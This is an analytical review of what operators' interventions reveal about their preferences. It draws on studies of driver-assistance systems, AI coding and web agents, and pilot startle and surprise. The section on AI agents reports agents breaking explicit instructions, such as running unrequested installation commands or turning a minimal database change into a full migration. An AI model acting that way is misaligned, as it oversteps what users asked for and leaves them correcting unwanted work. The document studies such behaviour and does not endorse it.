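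Twenty-six people took part, but the researchers discarded the data from nine because of poor notes, faulty data loggers and other problems. The remaining 17 drivers covered 4,334 km in 165 drives and intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes. The table lists their reasons for intervening. Each percentage is an average of the drivers' own percentages, so people with long commutes don't count for more than people with short ones.

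| Reason for intervening | Share | Most common cases |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Changing the speed on a straight road, or in a bend, turn or roundabout; speeding up or slowing down at a different point when the limit changes |
| Traffic the system was not built for | 27.7% | Giving way; stopping at red lights; restarting after a long stop |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | The sensors missed a vehicle ahead or followed the wrong one; the system had the wrong speed limit |
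| Unintentional | 2.3% | |
| Unknown | 2.3% | |
| Other | 1.4% | |

An observer who assumed that every intervention meant the driver disliked the system's style would have been wrong almost half the time. Interventions that express a preference are like the complaint about the early train, and those that correct wrong data are like the complaint about the old address.

Braking was a rather poor sign of disapproval in this car. By the study's percentages, drivers braked roughly 580 times to give way or stop at a red light, about twice as often as they intervened because they preferred a lower speed. Most drivers who disliked the car's speed thought it was too slow. On straight roads, 85% of the preference interventions took the car above the legal speed limit, usually when the driver raised the set speed slightly with a lever.

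These drivers plainly disapproved of what the car was doing, even though it was obeying the law. Their disapproval is evidence of what they want, but a manufacturer could accept that evidence and still decline to build a car that speeds by default.

The drivers also differed in what they corrected. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the legal limit, and only three ever used the lever to set it below. Six drivers accounted for more than 80% of the times someone slowed down later than the system would have before a lower limit. A correction that one person repeats and most others never make probably reflects that person's taste. The comparison is imperfect because the drivers had different commutes, and a driver whose route has no sharp bends can't correct how the car takes them.

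If corrections express disapproval, people who make more of them should be less satisfied. Schwager and colleagues compared each driver's interventions per minute with how satisfied the driver said they were at the end of the week, and found that drivers who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. Spearman's correlation, which compares the drivers' rankings on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.60 (*p* = 0.011).

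The correlation was −0.53 and statistically significant for interventions inside the system's operational design domain, but −0.32 and not significant for those outside it, such as braking at red lights. The researchers suggest that drivers may be more lenient about situations they know the system can't handle.

Seventeen drivers are too few to show this, though it is plausible and fits the idea that only some interventions express disapproval. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.81 to −0.06 for the correlation of −0.53, and about −0.69 to +0.20 for the correlation of −0.32. These intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could easily be the same. The interventions inside the domain also include corrections of wrong data, so the correlation of −0.53 doesn't reflect only the drivers' tastes. The correlations also don't show the direction of causation,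 since a driver who is unhappy with the system for some other reason may step in more readily.

The drivers' questionnaire answers support the link more directly. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less, and 13 were satisfied with how the system behaved when they did not intervene.

All the participants worked for the company that made the car, and they drove a Cayenne or a 911 on mostly rural roads. The researchers asked them to use the system as much as possible, whereas in ordinary life someone who strongly disliked it might leave it off and never correct it. The figure of 53.7% therefore describes this system and these drivers. A system that could handle red lights would need fewer interventions at them, so the share due to preference would presumably rise even if the drivers' tastes stayed the same.

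### Reasons that researchers had to infer

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have recorded far more driving, more than 750,000 miles in cars with level 2 systems, but their recordings don't include the drivers' reasons. Yang and colleagues took 739 takeovers from these recordings. In 467 of them (63%), the car's speed and steering hardly changed afterwards, so the car's movement reveals least about the most common kind of takeover.

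In another 100 takeovers, or 14%, the car had been following slow traffic closely, and the driver then accelerated hard or steered sharply. Yang and colleagues attributed most of these to the system braking or steering strongly when the driver didn't want it to.

This 14% and the 54% in the Porsche study measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that drivers of the American cars had fewer objections. Yang and colleagues counted a takeover only when the system switched off and the driver then drove by hand for at least ten seconds. Their data would not include a driver who raised the set speed and left the system on. Their method would have missed the most common way of expressing disapproval in the Porsche study, where about one intervention in six was a driver using the lever to set a speed above the limit on a straight road.

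Video can give some indication of why drivers take over. Schwager and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same MIT recordings, in which Pnina Gershon and colleagues examined 428 occasions when Super Cruise switched off, across 14 drivers. They classified the takeovers that drivers started as strategic, manoeuvre or control, depending on whether the driver was following a route, carrying out a manoeuvre or making a moment-to-moment adjustment. These labels describe what the driver was doing, which an observer can often see, but don't establish whether the driver disliked the car's behaviour. A driver may adjust the steering because they like to keep further from lorries, or because the car has lost track of the lane.

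Many takeovers also happen before the car has done anything the driver could object to, as when drivers brake early for a motorway exit. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, cites other research in which drivers took over ahead of roadworks, bad weather and emergency vehicles. Such a driver may be acting on a prediction that the car will handle the situation badly, and that prediction could be wrong.

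Researchers can also learn the reasons by having drivers think aloud. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road. A hidden professional driver imitated an automated system for traffic jams, which kept to its lane and never went above 60 km/h. The assessors could take control by pressing two buttons, and the system sometimes prompted them to do so.

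They took control 43 times without being asked. They often complained that the car was going too slowly for the surrounding traffic, or that it had left a gap so large that other cars would cut in. At other times they wanted to take an exit or change lanes to let someone merge, which the system could not do. When the system asked them to take over, they pressed the buttons almost at once and looked for the reason afterwards. Pressing the buttons could therefore mean that a driver had a considered objection to the car's driving, wanted to leave the motorway, or was just responding quickly to an alert.

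The objections are quite convincing, because the assessors voiced them at the time and judge driving for a living. The number of objections, 43, is much less informative, because three of the four experimenters tended to let awkward situations develop, for example by allowing the gap ahead to grow, which gave the assessors more occasions to object.

### Interruptions of AI agents

In each turn with an AI programming agent, the user sends a message, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

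Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but they also give it more freedom, so the interruptions may not mean that they like it less. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens and so has little need to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic thinks this change in supervision explains the rise in interruptions, though it allows that experienced users may also set harder tasks. If Anthropic is right, the same objection could be recorded as a refusal for a beginner and as an interruption for an experienced user.

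Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reasons were:

- to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%)
- because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%)
- because the user had enough help to carry on alone (7%)
- because the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code (7%)
- to change the requirements in the middle of the task (5%)

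In 14% of interruptions, the user has had enough help or wants to do the next step themselves, and may have no complaint. In another 5%, the user wants something new and changes the requirements. In the 17% where the user finds the agent slow or excessive, they do seem to dislike its behaviour, though a user may also stop a program that has frozen. The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it includes both users who supply a fact the agent couldn't have known and users who correct a bad decision. The listed reasons add up to 68%, so about a third of the interruptions had some other reason or none that Claude could identify.

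The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from reading the conversations to check them, though it compared Claude's classifications with internal data where it could. An agent that misunderstood what a user wanted may well have trouble explaining why the user stopped it.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) were able to read the conversations in *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of these reactions.

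Some of the interruptions clearly meet the conditions for disapproval. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a text file that describes the project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word. The user's wishes had not changed, and they had no new facts to offer. They stopped the agent because it was doing something they had not asked for.

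Users also tend to interrupt when the agent has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. This step came right before 14.7% of interruptions but made up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. These users could read the plan and had time to think about it, so their objections are probably more considered than those of people who stop a command as it scrolls past.

Pushback after the agent has finished is more mixed. Baumann and colleagues distinguish corrections, rejections and failure reports. A rejection, such as telling the agent to undo its work, is the closest to plain dislike. But their corrections include supplying missing context, pointing out factual errors and changing the requirements, so the person in York and the person with the new meeting date would both count. A user who reports that the program still crashes wants the same result the agent was trying to produce.

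The labels are also unreliable. A small language model assigned them, and in a test on 100 messages it agreed with human judgements about the category for 67% and about whether the message was pushback at all for 79%. The exact figure of 45.7% is therefore doubtful, although pushback is clearly common.

The collection also omits some of the strongest disapproval, because the tool never publishes the log if a user gives up and abandons everything the agent has done. A model rated 87.5% of the remaining sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Many users evidently correct the agent repeatedly and still get what they came for. Like the Porsche drivers, they may dislike particular steps without disapproving of the agent as a whole.

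A larger study shows how easily an observer can see a complaint where there is none. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for breakdowns that developers had objected to. The model reported 29,896. The researchers checked a sample and found that it often reported a problem because the agent had departed from the model's own standard of good behaviour, though the developer had not complained. It also attributed failures to agents when the log didn't contain the cause. A second round of checking removed 46% of the reports.

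In 38% of the 16,118 remaining episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. One developer had asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in a single database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. An observer can be fairly confident why the developer pushed back here, because the developer had stated the preference before the agent acted. Even so, Tang and colleagues studied only what developers had asked for and meant, not their preferences in general, because they did not think chat logs could reliably show more.

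Asking people why they intervene avoids having to guess from a log. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents. 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it has changed more than they requested. Fewer said they step in because the agent is about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

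These figures are shares of people, who could choose several reasons, while Anthropic's are shares of interruptions. A developer who steps in over a risky command once a year counts as much in the survey as one who does it every day. The survey also depends on memory, and people may remember the time an agent went badly wrong better than the many times they stopped it because they had what they needed. This may partly explain why interventions look more like objections in the survey than in Anthropic's data.

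How much an intervention reveals also depends on the habits of the person who makes it. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people carry out web tasks such as shopping and searching for jobs with the help of an agent. The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late in the task they did it and whether they then handed control back. They sorted the participants into four groups:

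- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often and kept swapping control with the agent.
- Collaborative users made brief, early corrections and nearly always handed control back.
- Takeover users seldom intervened, but when they did, usually late in the task, they tended to finish the job themselves.

If a hands-off user stops the agent, something has probably gone wrong, but a takeover user who stops it near the end may just prefer to press the final button themselves. An observer therefore needs to know how a person usually behaves before inferring much from one intervention. The four groups are only a rough guide, since the researchers chose the number of groups in advance and had about five people for each.

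Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would intervene. In a later trial, users rated agents with these predictions 36.8% more useful than those without them. Predicting that a user is likely to step in at the payment page can help an agent even if it is unclear whether the user distrusts the agent, dislikes its choice or wants to check the address.

### Preferences formed while watching

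People in the web study often mentioned a preference only after seeing the agent go against it. For example, someone would ask the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, then name one when the agent chose another. Guo and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the agent's actions and the user's preferences. That description suggests that the user had the preference from the start, which may not be true.

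Three hypothetical shoppers stop the agent at this point and ask for Brand A. Ana has bought Brand A for years and forgot to mention it. Ben has never thought about brands but dislikes paying too much, and he has just noticed on the page that Brand A is cheaper. Carl had no view about toothpaste until he saw a row of boxes and took a liking to one.

All three now disapprove of the agent's choice because they would prefer it to have chosen Brand A. But only Ana preferred that brand when the agent chose. Ben had a preference about price, and learned from the page which brand fit it. Carl had no preference about brands until he looked. His intervention is good evidence of what he wants now, but no evidence that the agent went against something he wanted earlier.

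One could reply that Carl already had a preference for Brand A that he hadn't noticed, because he was disposed to like it once he saw it. That seems reasonable if he would have picked Brand A however the page arranged the boxes. But if he would have picked Brand B had it come first, the order of the page helped produce his preference, and there was no fact about his favourite brand for the agent to discover.

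An experimenter could test this by showing the options to different groups of people in different orders and comparing their corrections. The experimenter would need separate groups because each person can see the page for the first time only once. The results would show how often preferences depend on the order, but not whether Carl's did.

The difference affects what an agent should remember. For Ana, it should remember the brand. For Ben, it should remember the concern about price, since Brand A may cost more next month. For Carl, it should perhaps remember only that he bought Brand A once. Asking beforehand which brand they wanted would have helped with Ana, who could have answered at once, but it might only have prompted Carl to make one up. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, whereas Baumann and colleagues found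 that Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

Programmers' instructions leave similar gaps. Tang and colleagues found that 27% of the breakdowns involved a misread intention, and that in 44% of those the developer had left something important unsaid. One agent, asked to split a long list into pages, made a list that kept loading as the user scrolled, but the developer wanted separate pages to click through. The log would look the same whether the developer had wanted separate pages all along or realised it only on seeing the endless list.

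Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, offer a more precise way to describe wishes that arise mid-task. They built simulated users from 89 recorded programming sessions. For each session, language models listed the user's wishes and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped each one. A user might ask for a test only after the agent has built the feature, object to a change only if the agent makes it too early, or give up one approach after learning a new fact. A wish counts as blocked until its conditions arise, and the simulated user doesn't mention it before then.

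To test whether the simulated users reacted to what an agent did, Kim and colleagues reran each session with two agents. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. They scored each run by how many of the user's goals the agent met, with a penalty if the simulated user had to send more messages than the real user had. The agent that avoided those actions scored higher in 66% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. With a rival simulator that worked from a script of the user's recorded messages, the figure was 56%, which was not significantly better than chance.

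This suggests that much of the pushback depends on what the agent does, and that a fixed list of the user's demands describes it poorly. The evidence is indirect, though, because the reactions came from simulated users. In about a third of the runs that Kim and colleagues checked, the simulated user asked for something too soon, and in about half it asked for extra work that the real user never requested.

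The method also can't distinguish Ana's case from Carl's. It represents every wish as one the person already had, but which applied only under certain conditions. That is true of Ana's brand preference but perhaps not of Carl's. A recording shows what one person came to want after seeing one series of events, but not what they would have wanted after seeing a different one.

If people already knew how they wanted an automated car to drive, a manufacturer could find out by watching them drive by hand. Schwager and colleagues review studies that tested this, and the results conflict. In some, drivers preferred a car that drove much as they did, so aggressive drivers liked an aggressive car. In others, aggressive and cautious drivers both preferred a cautious one. The studies used different situations, and many put people in simulators or passenger seats, so it is hard to say which result is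 right. But if some aggressive drivers do want a cautious car, they may discover this only by riding in one, and they may still be finding out what they like when they make their first corrections.

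## Startle, surprise and accidental inputs

A pilot who hears an explosion may move the controls before forming any opinion of what the aircraft is doing. Pilots and investigators often attribute such movements to startle, but they use the word both for involuntary jerks and for movements the pilot chose to make while confused about what was happening.

### Two reactions to an unexpected event

Startle is an involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense event such as a gunshot. The eyes blink, the head ducks and the shoulders rise. *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck* (Rivera, Talone et al., 2014) reviews decades of laboratory work on how long this takes. The reflex always begins within a tenth of a second and lasts from about 0.3 seconds when mild to 1.5 seconds when strong. The after-effects last longer. People are worse at simple movements for up to 3 seconds, at continuous tracking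 (a task similar to steering) for up to 10 seconds, and at mental arithmetic for 30 to 60 seconds.

Surprise is the mental response to a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. It doesn't require a loud noise, or even an event. Rivera and colleagues quote a pilot who was surprised to find a display of nearby aircraft empty. In an experiment they describe, a surprising event made 78% of participants pause what they were doing for about a second on average. The pause can be much longer when the mismatch is large, because the person has more to work out.

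Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. People who knew exactly when someone would fire a blank pistol were no longer surprised, but they still flinched, though less strongly. A pilot in a thunderstorm may likewise jump at a lightning strike they expected. But an autopilot that quietly does something odd can surprise a pilot without startling them.

The timing of an input reveals a good deal about whether the operator decided to make it. If an input begins a twentieth of a second after a bang, the operator can't have decided to make it. An operator who acts five seconds after the bang has almost certainly made some kind of decision, though perhaps a bad one.

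### From the event to the wrong action

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, combined earlier research into a model of how startle and surprise lead pilots to act wrongly. Its main concept is the *frame*, which is a person's understanding of the situation they are in, including how things work, what will probably happen next and what they should do. The model has roughly five steps:

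1. **Event.** Something happens and the pilot perceives it. The current frame guides the pilot's attention, so they can easily miss a faint sign that doesn't fit it.
2. **Appraisal.** The pilot first judges, quickly and almost automatically, whether the event is a threat, and may be startled. If the event clearly doesn't fit the frame, the pilot is also surprised, and begins a slower and more deliberate appraisal.
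3. **Stress.** Startle and surprise can both cause stress. A stressed pilot has less working memory, finds it harder to switch between tasks, and attends to whatever seems most threatening at the expense of the plan.
4. **Reframing.** The pilot can dismiss the odd sign as a misperception, add some detail to the frame, or replace the frame with a new one. People tend to avoid replacing it, and stress makes this harder still, so they often settle on a familiar explanation that is wrong.
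5. **Action.** The pilot acts on the frame they now have. The aircraft responds, which is a new event, and the cycle starts again.

Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, applies the model to an incident near Brisbane in 2013. A Boeing 737 unexpectedly began to climb because the crew had selected an autopilot mode by mistake. When they noticed, they disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft began to bank left because the rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew assumed the autopilot was causing the bank and took 80 seconds to realise it wasn't engaged. If asked during that time, they would probably have made a sincere but mistaken complaint about the autopilot.

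A pilot who misunderstands what the aircraft is doing can do the opposite of what they want. In 2004 the captain of Flash Airlines Flight 604 began a long left turn, during which the aircraft rolled to the right too gently for anyone to feel it. When the first officer pointed this out, the captain asked, "How turning right?", and then rolled further right until the aircraft was out of control. Landman thinks the captain still believed the aircraft was banked left and so misread the artificial horizon, although not all the investigating parties ruled out other causes. In two experiments, Landman misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was banked and then asked them to level it. The false expectation led some of them to roll the wrong way, and they did so too quickly for Landman to blame the error on their being overwhelmed.

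The model specifies which steps make others more or less likely, but not by how much. This is an important weakness when explaining accidents, because someone who already knows how a flight ended can make the model fit almost any story. Researchers can still test some of its predictions, including that pilots will perform a practised procedure worse when they don't expect to need it.

### What pilots did in simulators

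Landman, Groen and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 airline pilots in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. The emergency was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to disconnect the automatic systems and then push the nose down before levelling the wings or adjusting the thrust. All 20 pilots first practised this recovery in the simulator.

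Each pilot then went through the same stall twice. In one run, the researchers told them it would happen as they crossed a landmark. In the other, the pilots believed they had moved on to a part of the session about illusions of movement, and an experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle levers. While they were looking at the scale, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. The order of the two runs varied between pilots.

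The researchers checked the recorded control inputs against four parts of the standard procedure:

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough to deal with the stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
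| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All 20 pilots recovered safely from both the expected and the unexpected stall, but none followed more steps of the procedure when surprised than when prepared. One pilot who had followed the whole procedure in the expected stall was slow to respond to the stall warning in the unexpected one, and pushed the nose down and rolled hard at the same time.

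Differences in what the pilots wanted can hardly explain these results. The same pilots faced the same stall twice in one session, and presumably wanted to keep the aircraft flying both times. They used the controls differently because of what they expected and where they were looking. The experiment can't fully separate these two causes, since the researchers distracted the pilots only in the unexpected run.

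It also can't show how much startle contributed. Landman and colleagues measured startle by asking pilots afterwards how startled they had been, from 0 to 10. The average startle rating was 1.2 for the expected stall and 4.3 for the unexpected one, and the average surprise rating was 1.4 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one. The skin's electrical conductance, which increases with stress and mental effort, rose more in the unexpected stall. Heart rate rose by 14 or 15 beats a minute in both. Nobody recorded whether the pilots blinked or flinched, so we don't know whether any of them made a reflex movement. The inputs the researchers scored began on average about four seconds after the tailwind, which is much too late for a reflex.

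A loud noise seems to delay pilots at least as readily as it makes them grab the controls. Landman describes an experiment by Wayne Martin and colleagues (2016) in which pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, once normally and once after an unexpected fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The noise gave them no reason to change their plans, but a third of them started the climb late. So startle may sometimes prevent an intervention the operator wants to make.

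A more recent experiment suggests that startle slows people's thinking a little. For *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), Chen, Landman and colleagues had 26 pilots each fly eight short simulator scenarios with events such as a lightning strike, an engine failure and a heavy piece of cargo sliding towards the tail. As each event happened, the pilots heard a series of digits and clicked a button once for odd digits and twice for even ones. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires that scored their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

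After allowing for differences between pilots and between scenarios, Chen and colleagues found that each extra point of startle went with answers 49 milliseconds slower. Four extra points, the most the scale allows, would correspond to a delay of about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no detectable effect of its own, and neither reaction affected how many answers were right. The task pilots faced in the emergency seems to have mattered more. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but pilots' answers were only 0.12 seconds slower than in a test on the runway. After the engine failure, when they had to keep the aircraft under control, their answers were 0.46 seconds slower.

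This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, because Landman and colleagues studied whether pilots used the right procedure, while Chen and colleagues studied how quickly pilots could classify numbers. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their surprising events may not have been complicated enough to require much rethinking. Their startle questionnaire deliberately covers more than the reflex. Only one of its six statements is about flinching, and others are about shock, fear, anger and stress. So the result probably concerns the stressful minute after a fright more than the first second.

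### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do without reliable speed data, and the pilot at the controls had to fly by hand. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. The pilot had taken over because the autopilot disconnected, not because they objected to it, so the interesting question is why they made the inputs that followed.

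When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft's nose was slightly down and it had begun to roll to the right. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot moved the control stick rapidly from side to side, nearly as far as it would go. The pilot also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The French investigation agency, the BEA, attributed the excessive size of these inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnection.

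Even these first inputs seem to have had a purpose. The aircraft was rolling, and levelling the wings requires moving the stick sideways. Another account by the Flight Safety Foundation describes the steep nose-up command as inadvertent, made while the pilot was levelling the wings in turbulence. Startle may explain why the inputs were so large, but not why the pilot moved the stick sideways. The reflex lasts 1.5 seconds at most, so it can't by itself account for ten seconds of raising the nose. An explanation based on startle has to include the stress and clumsiness that follow the reflex.

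The later inputs are even harder to attribute to startle. The BEA's flight data show that between about 13 and 20 seconds after the disconnection, the pilot was still holding the nose up and swinging the stick well to the left and then to the right. According to FlightGlobal, the relief pilot noticed they were climbing at about 20 seconds. The pilot at the controls replied, "Okay, okay, I'm going back down", and pushed the nose down, but not far enough to stop the climb. According to the Insurance Journal (2011), he kept commanding nose-up when the stall warning sounded again 46 seconds into the emergency, which lasted about four minutes. The warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

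The crew had decided earlier not to climb, and the pilot had just said they were going down. An observer who had only the recorded stick movements might still conclude that the pilot wanted to climb.

Landman suggests that the crew mistakenly believed they were flying too fast. Their training had taught them the dangers of excessive speed but had hardly prepared them for a stall at high altitude. Raising the nose makes sense if the aircraft is too fast, but it prolongs a stall. On this account, the pilot was responding reasonably to an overspeed that wasn't happening. Nobody can be sure of this, since no recorder captures what a pilot believes, but it explains minutes of nose-up inputs far better than a reflex does.

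The BEA used the word "startle" broadly. In its final report, which Landman quotes, it concludes that the startle effect played a major part in upsetting the flight path and in how the two pilots understood the situation. That could be true of the first minute, since people in laboratories have trouble with arithmetic for up to a minute after a loud noise. But it can hardly explain what the pilots did in the third and fourth minutes. Rivera and colleagues, who define the words more strictly, say the BEA named *surprise* as one of the main factors in the same report.

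### How often startle is to blame

Rivera and colleagues also searched 20 years of voluntary reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to find out how common the two reactions are. They found 902 reports in which a flight crew described surprise and 134 in which a crew described startle. Only 49 of the 134 seemed to involve real startle, as when a balloon passed 50 feet in front of an aircraft and the captain yelled and ducked. In the other 85, the pilots probably meant they were surprised. For example, one reported being startled when the captain turned back to Atlanta without asking them.

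None of the 49 real cases had a bad outcome, such as loss of control. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction* (Talone, Rivera and colleagues, 2015), concludes that the reflex is unlikely to produce catastrophic control inputs, except possibly in flight close to the ground, where a pilot has less time to undo a mistake. The rejected take-offs at Frankfurt, where captains had only a second or two to interpret a bang, fall under that exception.

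Their argument is good but not conclusive. Only one person classified each report, and pilots who flinched may not have thought it worth mentioning. Pilots also have to survive to file a report, so the worst cases are missing. Even if 3% of startles ended badly, a random sample of 49 would have about a 22% chance of including none that did. Talone and colleagues partly addressed the missing cases by also searching American accident reports, where "startle" and its variants appeared in 4, "surprise" in 26 and "distraction" in 56. But this search could only find reports that used those words, and investigators may not mention a reaction that left no trace.

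Other researchers think startle is a much more serious problem. In *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, Sharma and Ganuthula (2026) searched 38,655 reports to the same NASA system and flagged 2,642 (6.8%) as involving startle or surprise. Crews lost control of the aircraft in 7.1% of the flagged reports and 3.0% of the rest. Sharma and Ganuthula take this as support for dedicated training in managing startle.

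But the study's search terms included "surprised", "panic", "scared" and "overwhelmed", so the result doesn't show that startle in particular is dangerous. Losing control of the aircraft may also have frightened the pilots, rather than fright causing the loss of control. The study provides decent evidence that frightening or unexpected events are associated with loss of control, but very little evidence about reflexes.

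Startle is also an appealing explanation after an accident, because it seems to account for an input that otherwise makes no sense. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* gives the example of Colgan Air Flight 3407, whose pilot pulled back on the controls as the aircraft approached a stall, and describes the pull as an instinctive reflex. That is physically possible, since a startled person tends to bend their elbows and curl their fingers, which would pull back a control column they were holding. But a pilot who had misunderstood the situation and meant to raise the nose could have made the same input.

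Investigators can't use startle to explain a sudden, excessive input if that input is their only evidence of startle. They need other evidence, such as an input that began within a tenth of a second of a loud noise, a cry on the voice recorder, or the pilot's own account. The BEA's explanation of the first inputs is plausible because a sudden event came immediately before them. There is much less evidence for startle when an input comes a minute after the last loud noise.

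Rivera and colleagues seem to be right that the reflex itself rarely causes an accident, at least at a safe height. Surprise is much more common, though it too is usually harmless. Chen (2025), in *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported being surprised by their automation about three times a year each. Of the 180 cases recorded, 90% didn't put the aircraft into an undesirable state, and 1% led to damage. So when an operator does something strange after an unexpected event, it is usually sensible to ask what they thought was happening before concluding that they acted by reflex.

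### Inputs that nobody meant to make

Operators also move controls by accident without being startled or surprised. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 broke off its approach to Miami because the crew suspected a fault in the nose landing gear. It climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west while everyone in the cockpit worked on the problem. Nobody noticed in time that the plane was gradually descending, and it hit the ground. The crash killed 99 people and two survivors died later, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*.

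The crew of Eastern Airlines 401 had relied on the autopilot's altitude-hold function to keep them at 2,000 feet, and a popular explanation is that someone released it by leaning on the control wheel. Code7700's *Case Study Eastern Airlines 401*, drawing on the NTSB's report, explains that a pilot could release altitude hold by pushing or pulling hard enough on the wheel. The rest of the autopilot stayed on, its lever didn't move, and no disconnection warning appeared. Normally, the only signs were that a small light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two panels. The autopilot's two pitch computers also didn't match, with one releasing altitude hold at 15 pounds of force and the other at 20.

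An accidental push on the wheel is a plausible account of how the descent began. But the NTSB's finding of probable cause, which This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972* reprints, was that the crew, distracted by the landing-gear problem, failed to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes and notice the descent.

Suppose someone did lean on the wheel. The autopilot would have responded exactly as it would to a pilot who wanted to change height, although nobody in the cockpit wanted that. The push would reveal nothing about the height the crew preferred, and their earlier choice to level off at 2,000 feet was much better evidence of that. The crew's failure to correct the descent doesn't show that they accepted it either, because they didn't know about it.

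What an operator does after noticing an accidental input is usually better evidence of their preferences than the input itself. A driver who accidentally switches off a driving system by turning the wheel too hard, then immediately switches it back on, seems to prefer having it on. If they leave it off, they may not mind, or they may just be busy. The operator's response is evidence only if they know what happened. If a clear warning had sounded when altitude hold disengaged, leaving it off would have been some evidence of what the crew wanted.

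Accidents like this are probably a small share of operators' interventions. Among the Porsche commuters, only 2.3% were unintentional. The proportion must depend on the machine, though, and will be higher if people can operate a control with an elbow while turning round.

### When a startled stop is still the right one

An operator who stops a machine by reflex hasn't shown that they disapprove of what it was doing, but the stop may still be good for them. For example, a factory worker might jerk back at a loud bang and hit the stop button before forming any belief about the bang. Suppose that 2% of such bangs come from a dangerous fault, and that the worker, given time to think, would want to stop whenever the chance of harm was above 1%. The worker would then have chosen to stop anyway.

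The same reflex can also work against the operator, as when a pilot hears a bang close to take-off speed and brakes. The pilot has formed no more of an opinion of the aircraft than the startled factory worker has of the machine, but a needless stop may do the pilot far more harm.

People usually look for the cause of a startling noise once the first reflex is over, and calm down if they find nothing wrong. What the factory worker does next reveals much more about their preferences than the stop itself. If they see that a pallet has fallen over and restart the machine, they probably had no objection to how it was running. If they examine the machine and leave it off, they may well object to how it was running. Asking them would help too, but a worker who feels foolish about jumping at a falling pallet may say they thought the machine sounded wrong.

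## Distrust and responses to alarms

Startle passes within seconds, but distrust can build over months and affect how an operator treats everything a machine does. Distrust is a low expectation that the machine will perform well. That expectation may match the machine's record or be much lower than the record justifies. Disapproval, by contrast, is an objection to something specific the machine did.

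Distrust of a system and dislike of its behaviour can occur separately. A driver may switch off the steering assistance before roadworks because they doubt the car can follow the temporary markings, even though they have no complaint about anything it has done on this trip. Another driver may be confident the car will get round a slip road safely but still find its speed there unpleasant.

We can tell the two apart by asking what each driver would do if they knew exactly how the car was about to behave. If the first driver knew that it would steer between the cones, they would have no reason to take over. The second driver would still intervene, because they already know how fast the car takes the bend and object to that speed.

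### Trust and self-confidence

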